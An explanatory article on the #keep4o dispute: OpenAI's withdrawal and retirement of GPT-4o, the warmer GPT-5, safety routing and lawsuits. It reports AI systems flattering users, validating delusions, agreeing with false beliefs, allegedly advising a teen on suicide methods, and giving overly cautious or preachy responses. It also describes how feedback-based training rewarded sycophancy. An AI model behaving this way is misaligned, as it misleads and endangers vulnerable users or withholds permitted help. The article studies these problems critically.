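# The #keep4o dispute after August 2025: the warmer GPT-5, safety routing and the retirement of GPT-4o

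## GPT-4o's return and the attempt to make GPT-5 warmer

The #keep4o dispute is between OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and a group of its users over GPT-4o, one of the language models ChatGPT has used. The group is named after the hashtag its members adopted when objecting to the model's removal and alteration. The dispute began in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT and restored it within days, and continued after the model's final retirement from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

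OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, it became the default model for hundreds of millions of people, and many of them grew fond of its conversational style. That style kept changing as OpenAI updated the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several updates, including one in January 2025 that made the model use emoji more often.

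GPT-5 became the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, it combines a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model that works through hard problems before answering, and a router that picks between them. In the ChatGPT app, OpenAI decides which models appear in the menu. Developers can also build the models into their own software through the API, a paid interface, where they can choose a snapshot, a dated version that stays fixed. OpenAI can remove a model from the app and keep it in the API.

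### The April update and the August reversal

Months before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, an update made the older model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

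In August OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT on the day GPT-5 arrived, with no notice period. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that developers kept their access through the API. In ChatGPT, old GPT-4o conversations now opened in GPT-5, and users protested at once. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, and that the company would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models.

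Four days later, on 12 August, Altman announced on X that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users. In the same post, which Willison copied in full, Altman wrote, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, made a similar commitment in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, comparing it to the company's practice in the API.

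Altman and Turley promised ChatGPT users advance notice but did not say how much. They did not promise to keep the model, and the remark about usage implied that they might not. For the API, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page currently sets a minimum notice period of six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a shorter one.

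### The update of 15 August

Only paying users got GPT-4o back. Everyone else still had the newer model, and on 15 August OpenAI changed GPT-5's default personality. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT release notes* that users had found the first version too reserved and professional. The new one would offer small acknowledgements, such as "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly mention the user's circumstances where relevant. OpenAI expected the difference to feel subtle. It also said that the new personality was no more sycophantic than the previous one on the same internal tests it had used for the system card.

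OpenAI's claim compared the update with GPT-5 as launched a week earlier, which was already much less sycophantic than GPT-4o by OpenAI's own measurements. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review of the launch, quotes those measurements from the system card. GPT-5's fast model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of test messages, and in early trials on real traffic sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. If the update left those results unchanged, the warmer GPT-5 was still much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But OpenAI's note on the update gave no figures, so outsiders had to take the result on trust.

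The tests also covered only sycophancy. In October OpenAI released a further update, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, to improve the model's replies to people in distress. The company credited this work with cutting unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* identifies the 15 August version as the baseline. So a model that had passed the sycophancy tests still had substantial problems, by OpenAI's own standards, in conversations with people in distress, where a warm manner might matter most.

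Altman presented customization, rather than the new personality, as the lasting answer, writing in a post reproduced in BGR's *AI Personality Changes* (2025) that "the real solution here remains letting users customize ChatGPT's style much more." OpenAI had taken a similar view in April, when it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. GPT-5 had come with four optional personalities (Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd), and the company described Listener as warm and laid-back, but the dispute was largely about the default.

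Some users replied to OpenAI's announcement that they wanted less warmth. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* collected several of these replies. Mark Valorian wanted a program that dispensed information sparingly and did not pretend to be human, and complained that a silent majority would suffer for a vocal minority. Gosucoder thought the change served people who become attached to AI over those who use it as a tool. A BGR writer who had long used ChatGPT also had no objection to the colder GPT-5. Roger Montti, in *Search Engine Journal*, quoted someone with a more specific worry, who said that a chatbot had praised their speculations about physics until they half believed they had discovered something, and that their spouse had to get them to log off and go for a walk. Replies to a company's post, like the protests against GPT-5,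 are a poor guide to what most users want.

Adding phrases such as "Good question" did little for people who wanted GPT-4o itself, because a friendlier opening doesn't change the length of an answer or how well a model sustains a character over a long conversation. *GPT-5 is supposed to be nicer now* (Ha, 2025) linked the update to complaints from users who simply preferred the older model. One Reddit user, whom Willison quoted a week before the update, relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay and long exchanges that depended on a lot of context, and found GPT-5 different enough in those areas to disrupt their work. Others complained that GPT-5's answers were shorter and less helpful.

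### Why warmth and sycophancy are hard to separate

OpenAI's August release note distinguished warmth, meaning small personal touches, from sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery that can feel insincere. In May, the company had used a broader idea of sycophancy that included validating doubts and reinforcing negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also defines it broadly, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The difference matters because a model can agree with a mistaken user without praising them or sounding insincere.

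Even the sample phrases are difficult to classify. "Great start" is a fair acknowledgement if the start is good, but it is flattery if the model has learned to open that way whatever the user submits, and a user who sees one reply can't tell which it is. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the related concern that, in the longer term, developers who train away obvious, obnoxious sycophancy may end up with a kind that users don't notice.

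Part of the difficulty comes from how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, as OpenAI described it, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. A person may press thumbs-up because a reply was kind or because it took their side, and the button doesn't record which. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of training on human feedback, adds that a model can seem more helpful simply by assuming that the user is right.

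OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness. The April update did well on the standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and sided with the users. It later promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. The claim of 15 August therefore rested on a kind of test that OpenAI had lacked in April, which makes the claim more credible.

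### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm

The best evidence on whether warmth itself does harm comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five existing models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. *Nature* published the final version on 29 April 2026. One of the models was GPT-4o, and the other four were open-weight models, which anyone can download (two sizes of Llama, a Mistral and a Qwen, as listed in Random Chaos' *Tuning LLMs for warmth makes them lie more to keep users happy*). The training encouraged empathetic phrasing, inclusive pronouns and validating language, with an explicit instruction to keep the facts accurate. The retrained models were rated warmer both on a linguistic measure and by people who did not know which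 version they were judging.

The researchers then asked both versions about medicine, false information and conspiracy theories, and evaluated more than 400,000 responses. The warm models made between 10 and 30 percentage points more errors on consequential tasks, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). They were also around 40% more likely to agree with a user's false belief. The accuracy gap was widest when users expressed sadness or other emotion.

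When a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, one original model answered that he had not and described his suicide in the Berlin bunker. The warm version of that model invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history together and suggested that declassified American documents supported the idea.

Any retraining can damage a model, so the researchers also trained versions to sound cold. These were as accurate as the originals, which suggests that warmth in particular made the other versions less accurate. The result also suggests that GPT-5's early reserve need not have reduced its accuracy.

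It is unclear how far these findings apply to the warmer GPT-5, because the researchers did not test GPT-5 and their models differed from it in ways that could change the result. OpenAI called its change subtle, whereas the experiment aimed for a shift in tone that raters could recognise. OpenAI did not disclose how it made the change. It also tested the result for sycophancy and could have corrected any problems it found, while the Oxford team wanted to see what warmth training did without such correction. GPT-4o was one of the five models in the experiment, but the researchers measured the effect of making it warmer still, so its inclusion does not settle anything about the GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT.

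Ibrahim and colleagues do show that warmth training can lower accuracy even when the trainers ask for accuracy, and they found this in models of different sizes from several companies. A developer who makes a chatbot friendlier should therefore measure factual errors as well as flattery, and include users who are upset or mistaken in the test. The researchers make a similar request for systematic testing of small changes in a model's character. OpenAI's August note partly met that request by reporting a sycophancy test, but it did not mention accuracy.

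### Changes of tone from GPT-5.1 onwards

OpenAI introduced the customisation that Altman wanted in stages. GPT-5.1 came out on 12 November 2025, and OpenAI described its fast version, GPT-5.1 Instant, as warmer by default and more conversational. The release included a new list of preset styles: Default, Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky, with Cynical and Nerdy still available. Changing the style now affected all of a user's conversations, including old ones. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December and, according to OpenAI, kept the warmer tone. On 19 December the company added separate controls that let users adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji, headings and lists.

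The controls settle the dispute over tone between users who want a friend and users who want a reference book, but they do not address the problem found in the Oxford experiment. If the effect holds for GPT-5.2, users who turn up the warmth will also get more agreement and more mistakes without asking for either, and people who are sad or lonely may be the most likely to turn it up. OpenAI published no accuracy or sycophancy figures for the different settings when it introduced them.

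OpenAI kept changing the default model's conversational style, and not always in the same direction. On 22 January 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February, three days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone". GPT-5.3 Instant, released on 3 March, had fewer needless caveats and dead ends, and OpenAI presented it as a direct response to complaints about tone and conversational flow. Within two weeks OpenAI was adjusting that model too, to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". On 28 May it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to make everyday conversation more natural and reduce overlong answers.

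Users who had chosen a newer personality could lose it too. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, the model it had advertised as warmer, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release. Six days later, the company began phasing out the Nerdy style and moving people who had chosen it to the default.

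## The dispute over moving emotional conversations to another model

By September 2025, paying users could again choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but it soon stopped answering every message they sent it. On the last weekend of that month, OpenAI began testing safety routing, in which ChatGPT passes a message it classifies as sensitive to a different model from the one the user chose (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*). Many of the people who had protested for GPT-4o's return valued it for personal and creative conversation, where sensitive subjects often come up.

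### How safety routing works

Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a statement on X, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, dates it to 27 September. ChatGPT assesses each message. If the conversation touches on what Turley called "sensitive and emotional topics", a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects may write the reply, whichever model the user selected. The switch lasts for one message, so the selected model answers the next one unless that also counts as sensitive. Turley added that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

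Users who inspected the technical data behind their chats found two names that Turley did not mention in his statement. The name gpt-5-chat-safety appeared on rerouted messages, and The Decoder linked the other, gpt-5-a-t-mini, to requests for something potentially illegal.

OpenAI has not published the criteria or error rate of the classifier that decides which messages are sensitive. It also has not disclosed what share of messages it reroutes or how gpt-5-chat-safety differs from the ordinary GPT-5. The heise article *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted at the time that nobody outside the company knew how sensitive a subject had to be to trigger a switch.

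Safety routing looks for sensitive content and overrides the user's choice of model. It has a different purpose from the router that arrived with GPT-5 in August, which picks between the fast model and the reasoning model for users who leave the choice to ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's case

OpenAI had announced the plan on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), which previewed 120 days of work on safety and mental health. The company wrote that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, "like when our system detects signs of acute distress", whichever model the user had selected. According to Bellan, the measures followed incidents in which ChatGPT had validated users' delusions, and a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who died by suicide after months of conversations with it.

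OpenAI favoured reasoning models because they spend longer working through the context before they answer. It trains them with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules as it prepares a reply. OpenAI reported that they followed its safety rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, estimated how many people the problem affected. One of its categories was emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to ChatGPT that comes at the expense of the user's wellbeing, obligations or relationships with other people. The table gives these estimates and the reduction in what OpenAI called undesired responses, those that fell short of its own guidelines.

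| Sign in the conversation | Users each week | Messages | Reduction in live traffic after GPT-5 was updated | Reduction compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal thinking or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in April, so 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people.

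The reductions in live traffic compare the updated GPT-5 with its own August version, so they are little help in judging whether moving a message away from GPT-4o was beneficial. The clinicians' ratings are more relevant to routing. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed on a reply only 71 to 77% of the time, but the result is still reasonable evidence that someone in serious difficulty was better off with the updated GPT-5. The ratings don't show whether a user who was merely fond of GPT-4o, or writing a sad story with it, gained anything from the switch.

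Outsiders also cannot tell whether the first users OpenAI rerouted, before it updated GPT-5 on 3 October, got better replies than GPT-4o would have given them, because the company gave no scores for gpt-5-chat-safety. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) does give automated test scores for the August and October versions of GPT-5. The August version gave acceptable replies in 27% of the mental health cases and 51% of the emotional reliance cases, compared with 93% and 98% for the October version. OpenAI had built these tests around cases its models handled badly, so the August scores exaggerate how often that version failed in normal use. On a separate test of short factual questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 46% for the August version to 44% for the October version.

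### The users' case

Users objected to the lack of notice as well as to the switch itself. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify them, but at least one user did see a label. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, that user described replies labeled as written by GPT-5 while the menu still showed GPT-4o. Users who see such a label learn of the switch only after it has happened, and they get no reason for it and no chance to refuse. The same user found the new replies flatter in tone, which disrupted creative writing.

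Users could not opt out either, as Nield confirmed in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*. This mattered most to subscribers, because they were paying partly for access to GPT-4o, and another model now answered some of their messages. One user quoted by Nield called the model menu "basically UI theater".

A Plus subscriber made a similar complaint on the forum in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*. OpenAI's support staff had told the subscriber that the switches were part of a safety routing test. But the subscriber's chats stayed on a restricted version of GPT-5 whatever the subject, which does not match Turley's account that a switch lasts for one message. The subscriber suspected a bug.

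Others felt that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Nield compared it to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September, two days after Turley's statement. Some critics thought the company was making it harder to distinguish protecting children from restricting everyone.

OpenAI had a better case for refusing an opt-out than for switching models without notice. A person in a crisis may be the one who turns the protection off. Altman argued similarly in a public question session in late October that the company had a duty to adults who were not in a state of mind to choose what they really wanted. A signed waiver would not change that, though he promised more freedom to adults who verified their age. On the lack of notice, he admitted that OpenAI had handled the introduction of routing badly.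 A warning might make some users feel that the company had marked them as unstable, but ChatGPT could have displayed the model's name without giving a reason.

### The Lex analysis

The most detailed public evidence about what triggered the router came from a user called Lex. In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), Lex examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, used the data behind each reply to see which model had written it, and classified the rerouted messages by their apparent intent.

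Many of the messages addressed ChatGPT as "Nexus", a name the tester had given it. Some of the messages that went to gpt-5-chat-safety showed no sign of distress. One expressed mild pleasure, and another asked how Nexus's view might differ from the language model's. Lex also presented two similar requests. GPT-5, the selected model, answered "Distil that last reply for me", while gpt-5-chat-safety answered "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me".

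Lex concluded that the router was policing affection towards the model. Lex argued that this contradicted OpenAI's description of routing as a response to acute distress, as well as Altman's statement on 16 September that adults who asked for flirtatious talk should get it. Lex also suggested that switching models without telling users might breach Australian consumer law.

This evidence is weaker than Lex claimed in calling it irrefutable, because it came from one person who had an interest in the outcome and chose which conversations to analyse. The messages were meant for GPT-5's automatic mode, so they don't show how often the router intervened when someone had selected GPT-4o. But Turley presented the statement as a response to complaints about GPT-4o's replies, which suggests that routing affected GPT-4o users too.

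The second request in the paired example added both praise and a name, and Lex did not show that the same conversation had preceded each request. OpenAI had said its router chose a model based on the context of the conversation, so an earlier message could have caused the switch. Lex's explanation of why the router acted is a guess based on the wording of the messages, because Lex could not see how the classifier worked.

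Even so, a few harmless messages being rerouted is enough to show that the router acted on more than acute distress. Turley's phrase "sensitive and emotional topics" was broad enough to include them. The 2 September announcement had mentioned acute distress only as an example, so it does not strictly conflict with Turley's statement, although its readers would probably have expected a system for emergencies. Calling the router "undisclosed" is only partly fair. OpenAI had said in advance that it would override users' choice of model, but it had not announced that the test had started or named the model it was using.

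Mistakes of this kind are hard to avoid when a system looks for something rare. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its October figures that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations meant accepting some false positives. It has not published its error rates, but a hypothetical example shows how a fairly accurate classifier could still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. Suppose it catches nine in ten messages that show suicidal thinking and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the rest. By OpenAI's estimate, about five in every 10,000 messages show suicidal thinking. The classifier would catch four or five of those and wrongly flag about 100 others.

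### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On 3 October OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, now handled signs of distress as well as the reasoning model did. It therefore began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model when a user had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. The replies came faster, but GPT-4o still didn't write them, and OpenAI still promised only that ChatGPT would identify the active model when asked.

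Altman promised a looser approach on 14 October. According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he admitted that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health, and said it could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases. But rerouting was still among the safeguards OpenAI listed on 27 October. The same day, the company updated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, with a section discouraging language that might contribute to isolation or emotional reliance.

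On 11 December, OpenAI stopped automatically sending difficult questions from users on the Free and Go plans to a reasoning model, and let those users choose reasoning themselves. This changed the general router for speed and reasoning but did not end safety routing. The announcement did not mention sensitive conversations or cover Plus subscribers. In March 2026, OpenAI made automatic switching to the reasoning model an optional setting on Plus and several other plans, but this too affected only the general router.

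OpenAI did more to address the complaint that it treated adults like children. In January 2026 it introduced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age and the times of day it is active. This lets OpenAI apply its protections for teenagers without imposing them on everyone, though adults it mistakes for minors have to verify their age, which they can do with a selfie, to avoid them.

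OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so most users no longer had GPT-4o conversations to reroute. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published in May, described the company's current approach. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages make a later request more dangerous, so that the model answering the user can refuse harmful details, calm the conversation or direct the person to help. A separate model also writes what OpenAI calls safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to another. OpenAI keeps these for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

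In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, these changes improved safe responses across several conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In ordinary chats, the company found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with the summaries and without them. It had published no comparable test of how safety routing affected ordinary conversations.

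The May work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, a much narrower range than Turley's "sensitive and emotional topics". OpenAI did not mention switching models in its account of that work, but it has not announced an end to safety routing, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT still reroutes some messages in 2026. OpenAI also did not say whether users can read the summaries about them, which raises a new question about openness.

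### Data that would settle the question

The first figure needed is the share of messages that ChatGPT rerouted in late 2025, both overall and for users who had selected GPT-4o. This could be compared with OpenAI's October estimates, in which the three kinds of warning sign together appeared in at most 0.09% of messages. A much higher rerouting rate would suggest that the system often acted on something else, although people who chose GPT-4o may have had more sensitive conversations than the average user.

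Clinicians would then need to read a random sample of rerouted messages in context, mixed with others that the selected model had answered, without knowing which were which. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health chatbot, used a similar method to look for risks that the chatbot's safeguards had missed. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the automatic classifier's decisions. If such a review finds no missed cases, a standard rule puts the true rate of missed cases below 3/600, or 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

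To measure unnecessary switches, reviewers would have to draw most of their sample from rerouted messages, because 600 random ChatGPT messages might include none. With 600 rerouted messages, they could estimate the proportion that expressed only ordinary emotion to within about four percentage points. They would first have to agree on what counts as ordinary emotion, and OpenAI's own clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the replies they judged.

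## The case for retiring GPT-4o

Safety routing had already diverted some messages from GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It would also retire GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, the small reasoning model o4-mini and the original GPT-5 that day, having announced GPT-5's retirement earlier. Most of the announcement was about GPT-4o, which OpenAI (2026) said "deserves special context".

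According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, organisations on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-4o for longer, until 3 April, inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. ChatGPT's voice and image features continued, because they run on separate models with a similar base.

Everyone else had fifteen days' notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August, and Turley had compared the commitment to OpenAI's practice in the API. For the API, OpenAI uses two weeks as an example of the notice it might give for a preview model, a type it advises businesses not to depend on. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* pointed out that OpenAI had announced the original GPT-5's retirement in November, which gave that model's users about three months.

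GPT-4o's users had reason to expect the model to be removed eventually. In the public question session in October, Altman promised to keep it available to paying adults, but only for the time being. When VentureBeat asked about the model in November, OpenAI still had not announced a date for removing it from ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's stated reasons

OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Their feedback had already shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

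OpenAI claimed that the successors were ready, but in the same announcement it promised further work on personality, creativity and "overly cautious or preachy responses". Three days before the retirement, it also made GPT-5.2 Instant's tone more measured. Users told Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.2 was not on the same wavelength as GPT-4o.

The point about effort is plausible, because a company has to test and maintain every model it offers. But OpenAI didn't say how much work the retirement would save, and it was still running versions of GPT-4o for developers.

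OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring GPT-4o did not include safety. The company mentioned its age-prediction system and its plans for an adult version of ChatGPT, but only as other work in progress. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, however, officials said in company meetings that they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move people to safer models. The Journal's sources were unnamed people briefed on the decision, but the account fits Altman's public remark in October that the model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want".

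If the Journal was right, OpenAI's announcement left out a reason that GPT-4o's users would have wanted to examine and dispute. The company was defending several lawsuits over the model at the time, and publicly calling GPT-4o unsafe could have helped the plaintiffs. There is no direct evidence that the lawsuits influenced the announcement.

### What 0.1% of users means

OpenAI did not say how many people made up the 0.1%. Press estimates of about 800,000 are based on an assumed total of 800 million weekly users. Fortune instead used an estimate of 100 million daily users and arrived at 100,000 people.

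The company's figure described what users chose each day, so the number of daily users is the more natural base, and 800,000 is probably too high for any single day. But someone who opened GPT-4o twice a week would be missing from most days' counts, so more people must have used it regularly than used it on a given day.

Protesters' more basic objection was that most of the people in the total could not have chosen GPT-4o. Free users had lost access in August. According to the Journal's article in To Vima, the model was open only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Protesters complained that the system kept defaulting to newer models. The low figure therefore partly reflects OpenAI's decisions about who could use GPT-4o and how easily.

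The share of paying users with access who chose GPT-4o would be more informative than the share of all users, but OpenAI did not give it in the announcement. As a hypothetical example, 0.1% of all users would equal 2% of paying users if one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, or 5% if one in 50 did.

Either share would be a small minority, so OpenAI was probably right that most people had moved on. That doesn't settle whether it should have kept the model for the rest. OpenAI had retrained its default model partly for another small group, the 0.15% of weekly users who showed signs of emotional reliance.

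### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

GPT-4o's critics made the safety case for retiring it, which OpenAI left out of its announcement. On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help him write a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also claim that OpenAI had technology to block certain requests and used it to protect copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

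Seven more suits followed on 6 November. Four concern people who died: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. In the other three, Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin are suing over delusions that they attribute to ChatGPT. In a memorandum that accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that all eight cases concern GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025.

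The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI released the product without reasonable safety testing and did not warn people about its risks. They say several features encouraged psychological dependence, including constant availability, sycophancy, humanlike expressions of empathy and a memory that accumulated intimate details. Memory and constant availability are features of ChatGPT as a whole, so retiring GPT-4o did not remove them.

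The same order, dated 3 February 2026, brought 12 suits together before one court in San Francisco. Press reports said 13, probably because the plaintiffs' lawyers had listed another case that Judge Stephen Murphy declined to include for lack of proper notice. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it.

The litigation has grown since then. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits in July and said plaintiffs' lawyers had warned that there could soon be 50 or more. There were 33 by 1 December, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a much broader set of complaints in those cases,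 from the collection of children's data to some models' sycophancy.

OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. If the court agrees, the company would avoid strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even if it took reasonable care. That would leave open whether GPT-4o contributed to anyone's death. By December 2026, the court had not settled whether ChatGPT is a product, and there had been no verdict that GPT-4o was defective or had caused a death.

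### How far the evidence points to GPT-4o

Some narrower claims have firmer evidence, though it does not show what caused any particular death. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that the April update to GPT-4o had raised safety concerns, and Altman later said that the model had harmed some users. The clinicians' ratings in October also favoured the updated GPT-5 for people in distress.

Case counts are weaker evidence that GPT-4o was unusually dangerous. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 reports of delusions linked to chatbots, and the Journal reported that most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model for more than a year in ChatGPT, by far the most widely used chatbot, so most reports from that period would involve it even if it were no more dangerous than its rivals. A fair comparison needs the number of cases per user, or per conversation, for each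 model.

One of the newer suits also suggests, if its allegations are true, that retiring GPT-4o did not remove all of the danger. Charbel Habib's son Mathias, who was 15, died in April 2026, more than two months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in its conversations with him and kept talking after he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March. His case is now among the coordinated suits, which Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* had described as arising from GPT-4o.

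### Roon and the argument from devotion

On 6 November 2025, the day the seven lawsuits began, an OpenAI researcher known on X as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. An aligned model reliably acts as its developers intend or in people's interests. Roon later apologised for the phrasing but stood by the reasoning, which VentureBeat set out.

People involved in OpenAI's training of GPT-4o told the Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their preferences to update the model. Roon thought this kind of training had made GPT-4o prone to flattering people, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing their delusions, which could feel like care in the short term. People who felt cared for then campaigned to keep the model, so roon regarded the campaign itself as evidence that something was wrong.

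A model's popularity doesn't prove that it is safe, as OpenAI had learned from the April update. Munmun De Choudhury of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who sits on OpenAI's wellbeing council, said that GPT-4o "kept a lot of people glued to it", which could be harmful.

Users' devotion to GPT-4o is evidence of harm only if people are more likely to become devoted to a harmful model than to a helpful one. A model that flattered lonely people would win loyal defenders, and so would one that helped them through a bad year. The protests fit both explanations without other information, such as whether users slept less or saw fewer friends. Treating protest as a symptom also leaves satisfied users with no way to object, because the more strongly they defend the model, the more harmful it is taken to be.

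OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance supports this reply because it requires more than attachment. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. He cried when he learned that OpenAI would retire the model. He was strongly attached to it, but by his account the attachment brought him closer to other people. His account doesn't show whether another model would have helped as much.

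Other testimony gives more support to roon. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England who values a GPT-4o persona named Jayce, thought the distress of losing the model could lead to suicides. Lampret meant this as a reason to keep it. If the prediction is right, some people had come to depend dangerously on a commercial product, which is a reason to worry about the product as well as its sudden withdrawal.

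The argument also assumes that most of the protesters were devoted to GPT-4o in this sense. The Decoder reported that a Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of #keep4o posts. We can't infer from this how many protesters were attached, because people who are attached to a model may also post about other things. But most of the posts did not clearly express attachment, and the argument from devotion hardly applies to subscribers who objected to losing a tool they had paid for.

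### GPT-4o's removal from the API

Developers kept access to GPT-4o after 13 February, though reports often confused the model's retirement from ChatGPT with a separate retirement in the API. VentureBeat reported the end of "API access" in November 2025, more than two months before OpenAI announced the ChatGPT retirement. It later corrected a statement that the API change would affect developers using GPT-4o for images and audio. The change applied only to chatgpt-4o-latest, a text version of the model for chat.

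OpenAI wrote on 29 January that there were no changes in the API "at this time". This was accurate about new decisions, but OpenAI had already scheduled the shutdown of chatgpt-4o-latest for 17 February, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. The remaining snapshots dated from 2024, so a ChatGPT user who moved to the API to keep the model would have found an earlier version without the 2025 updates.

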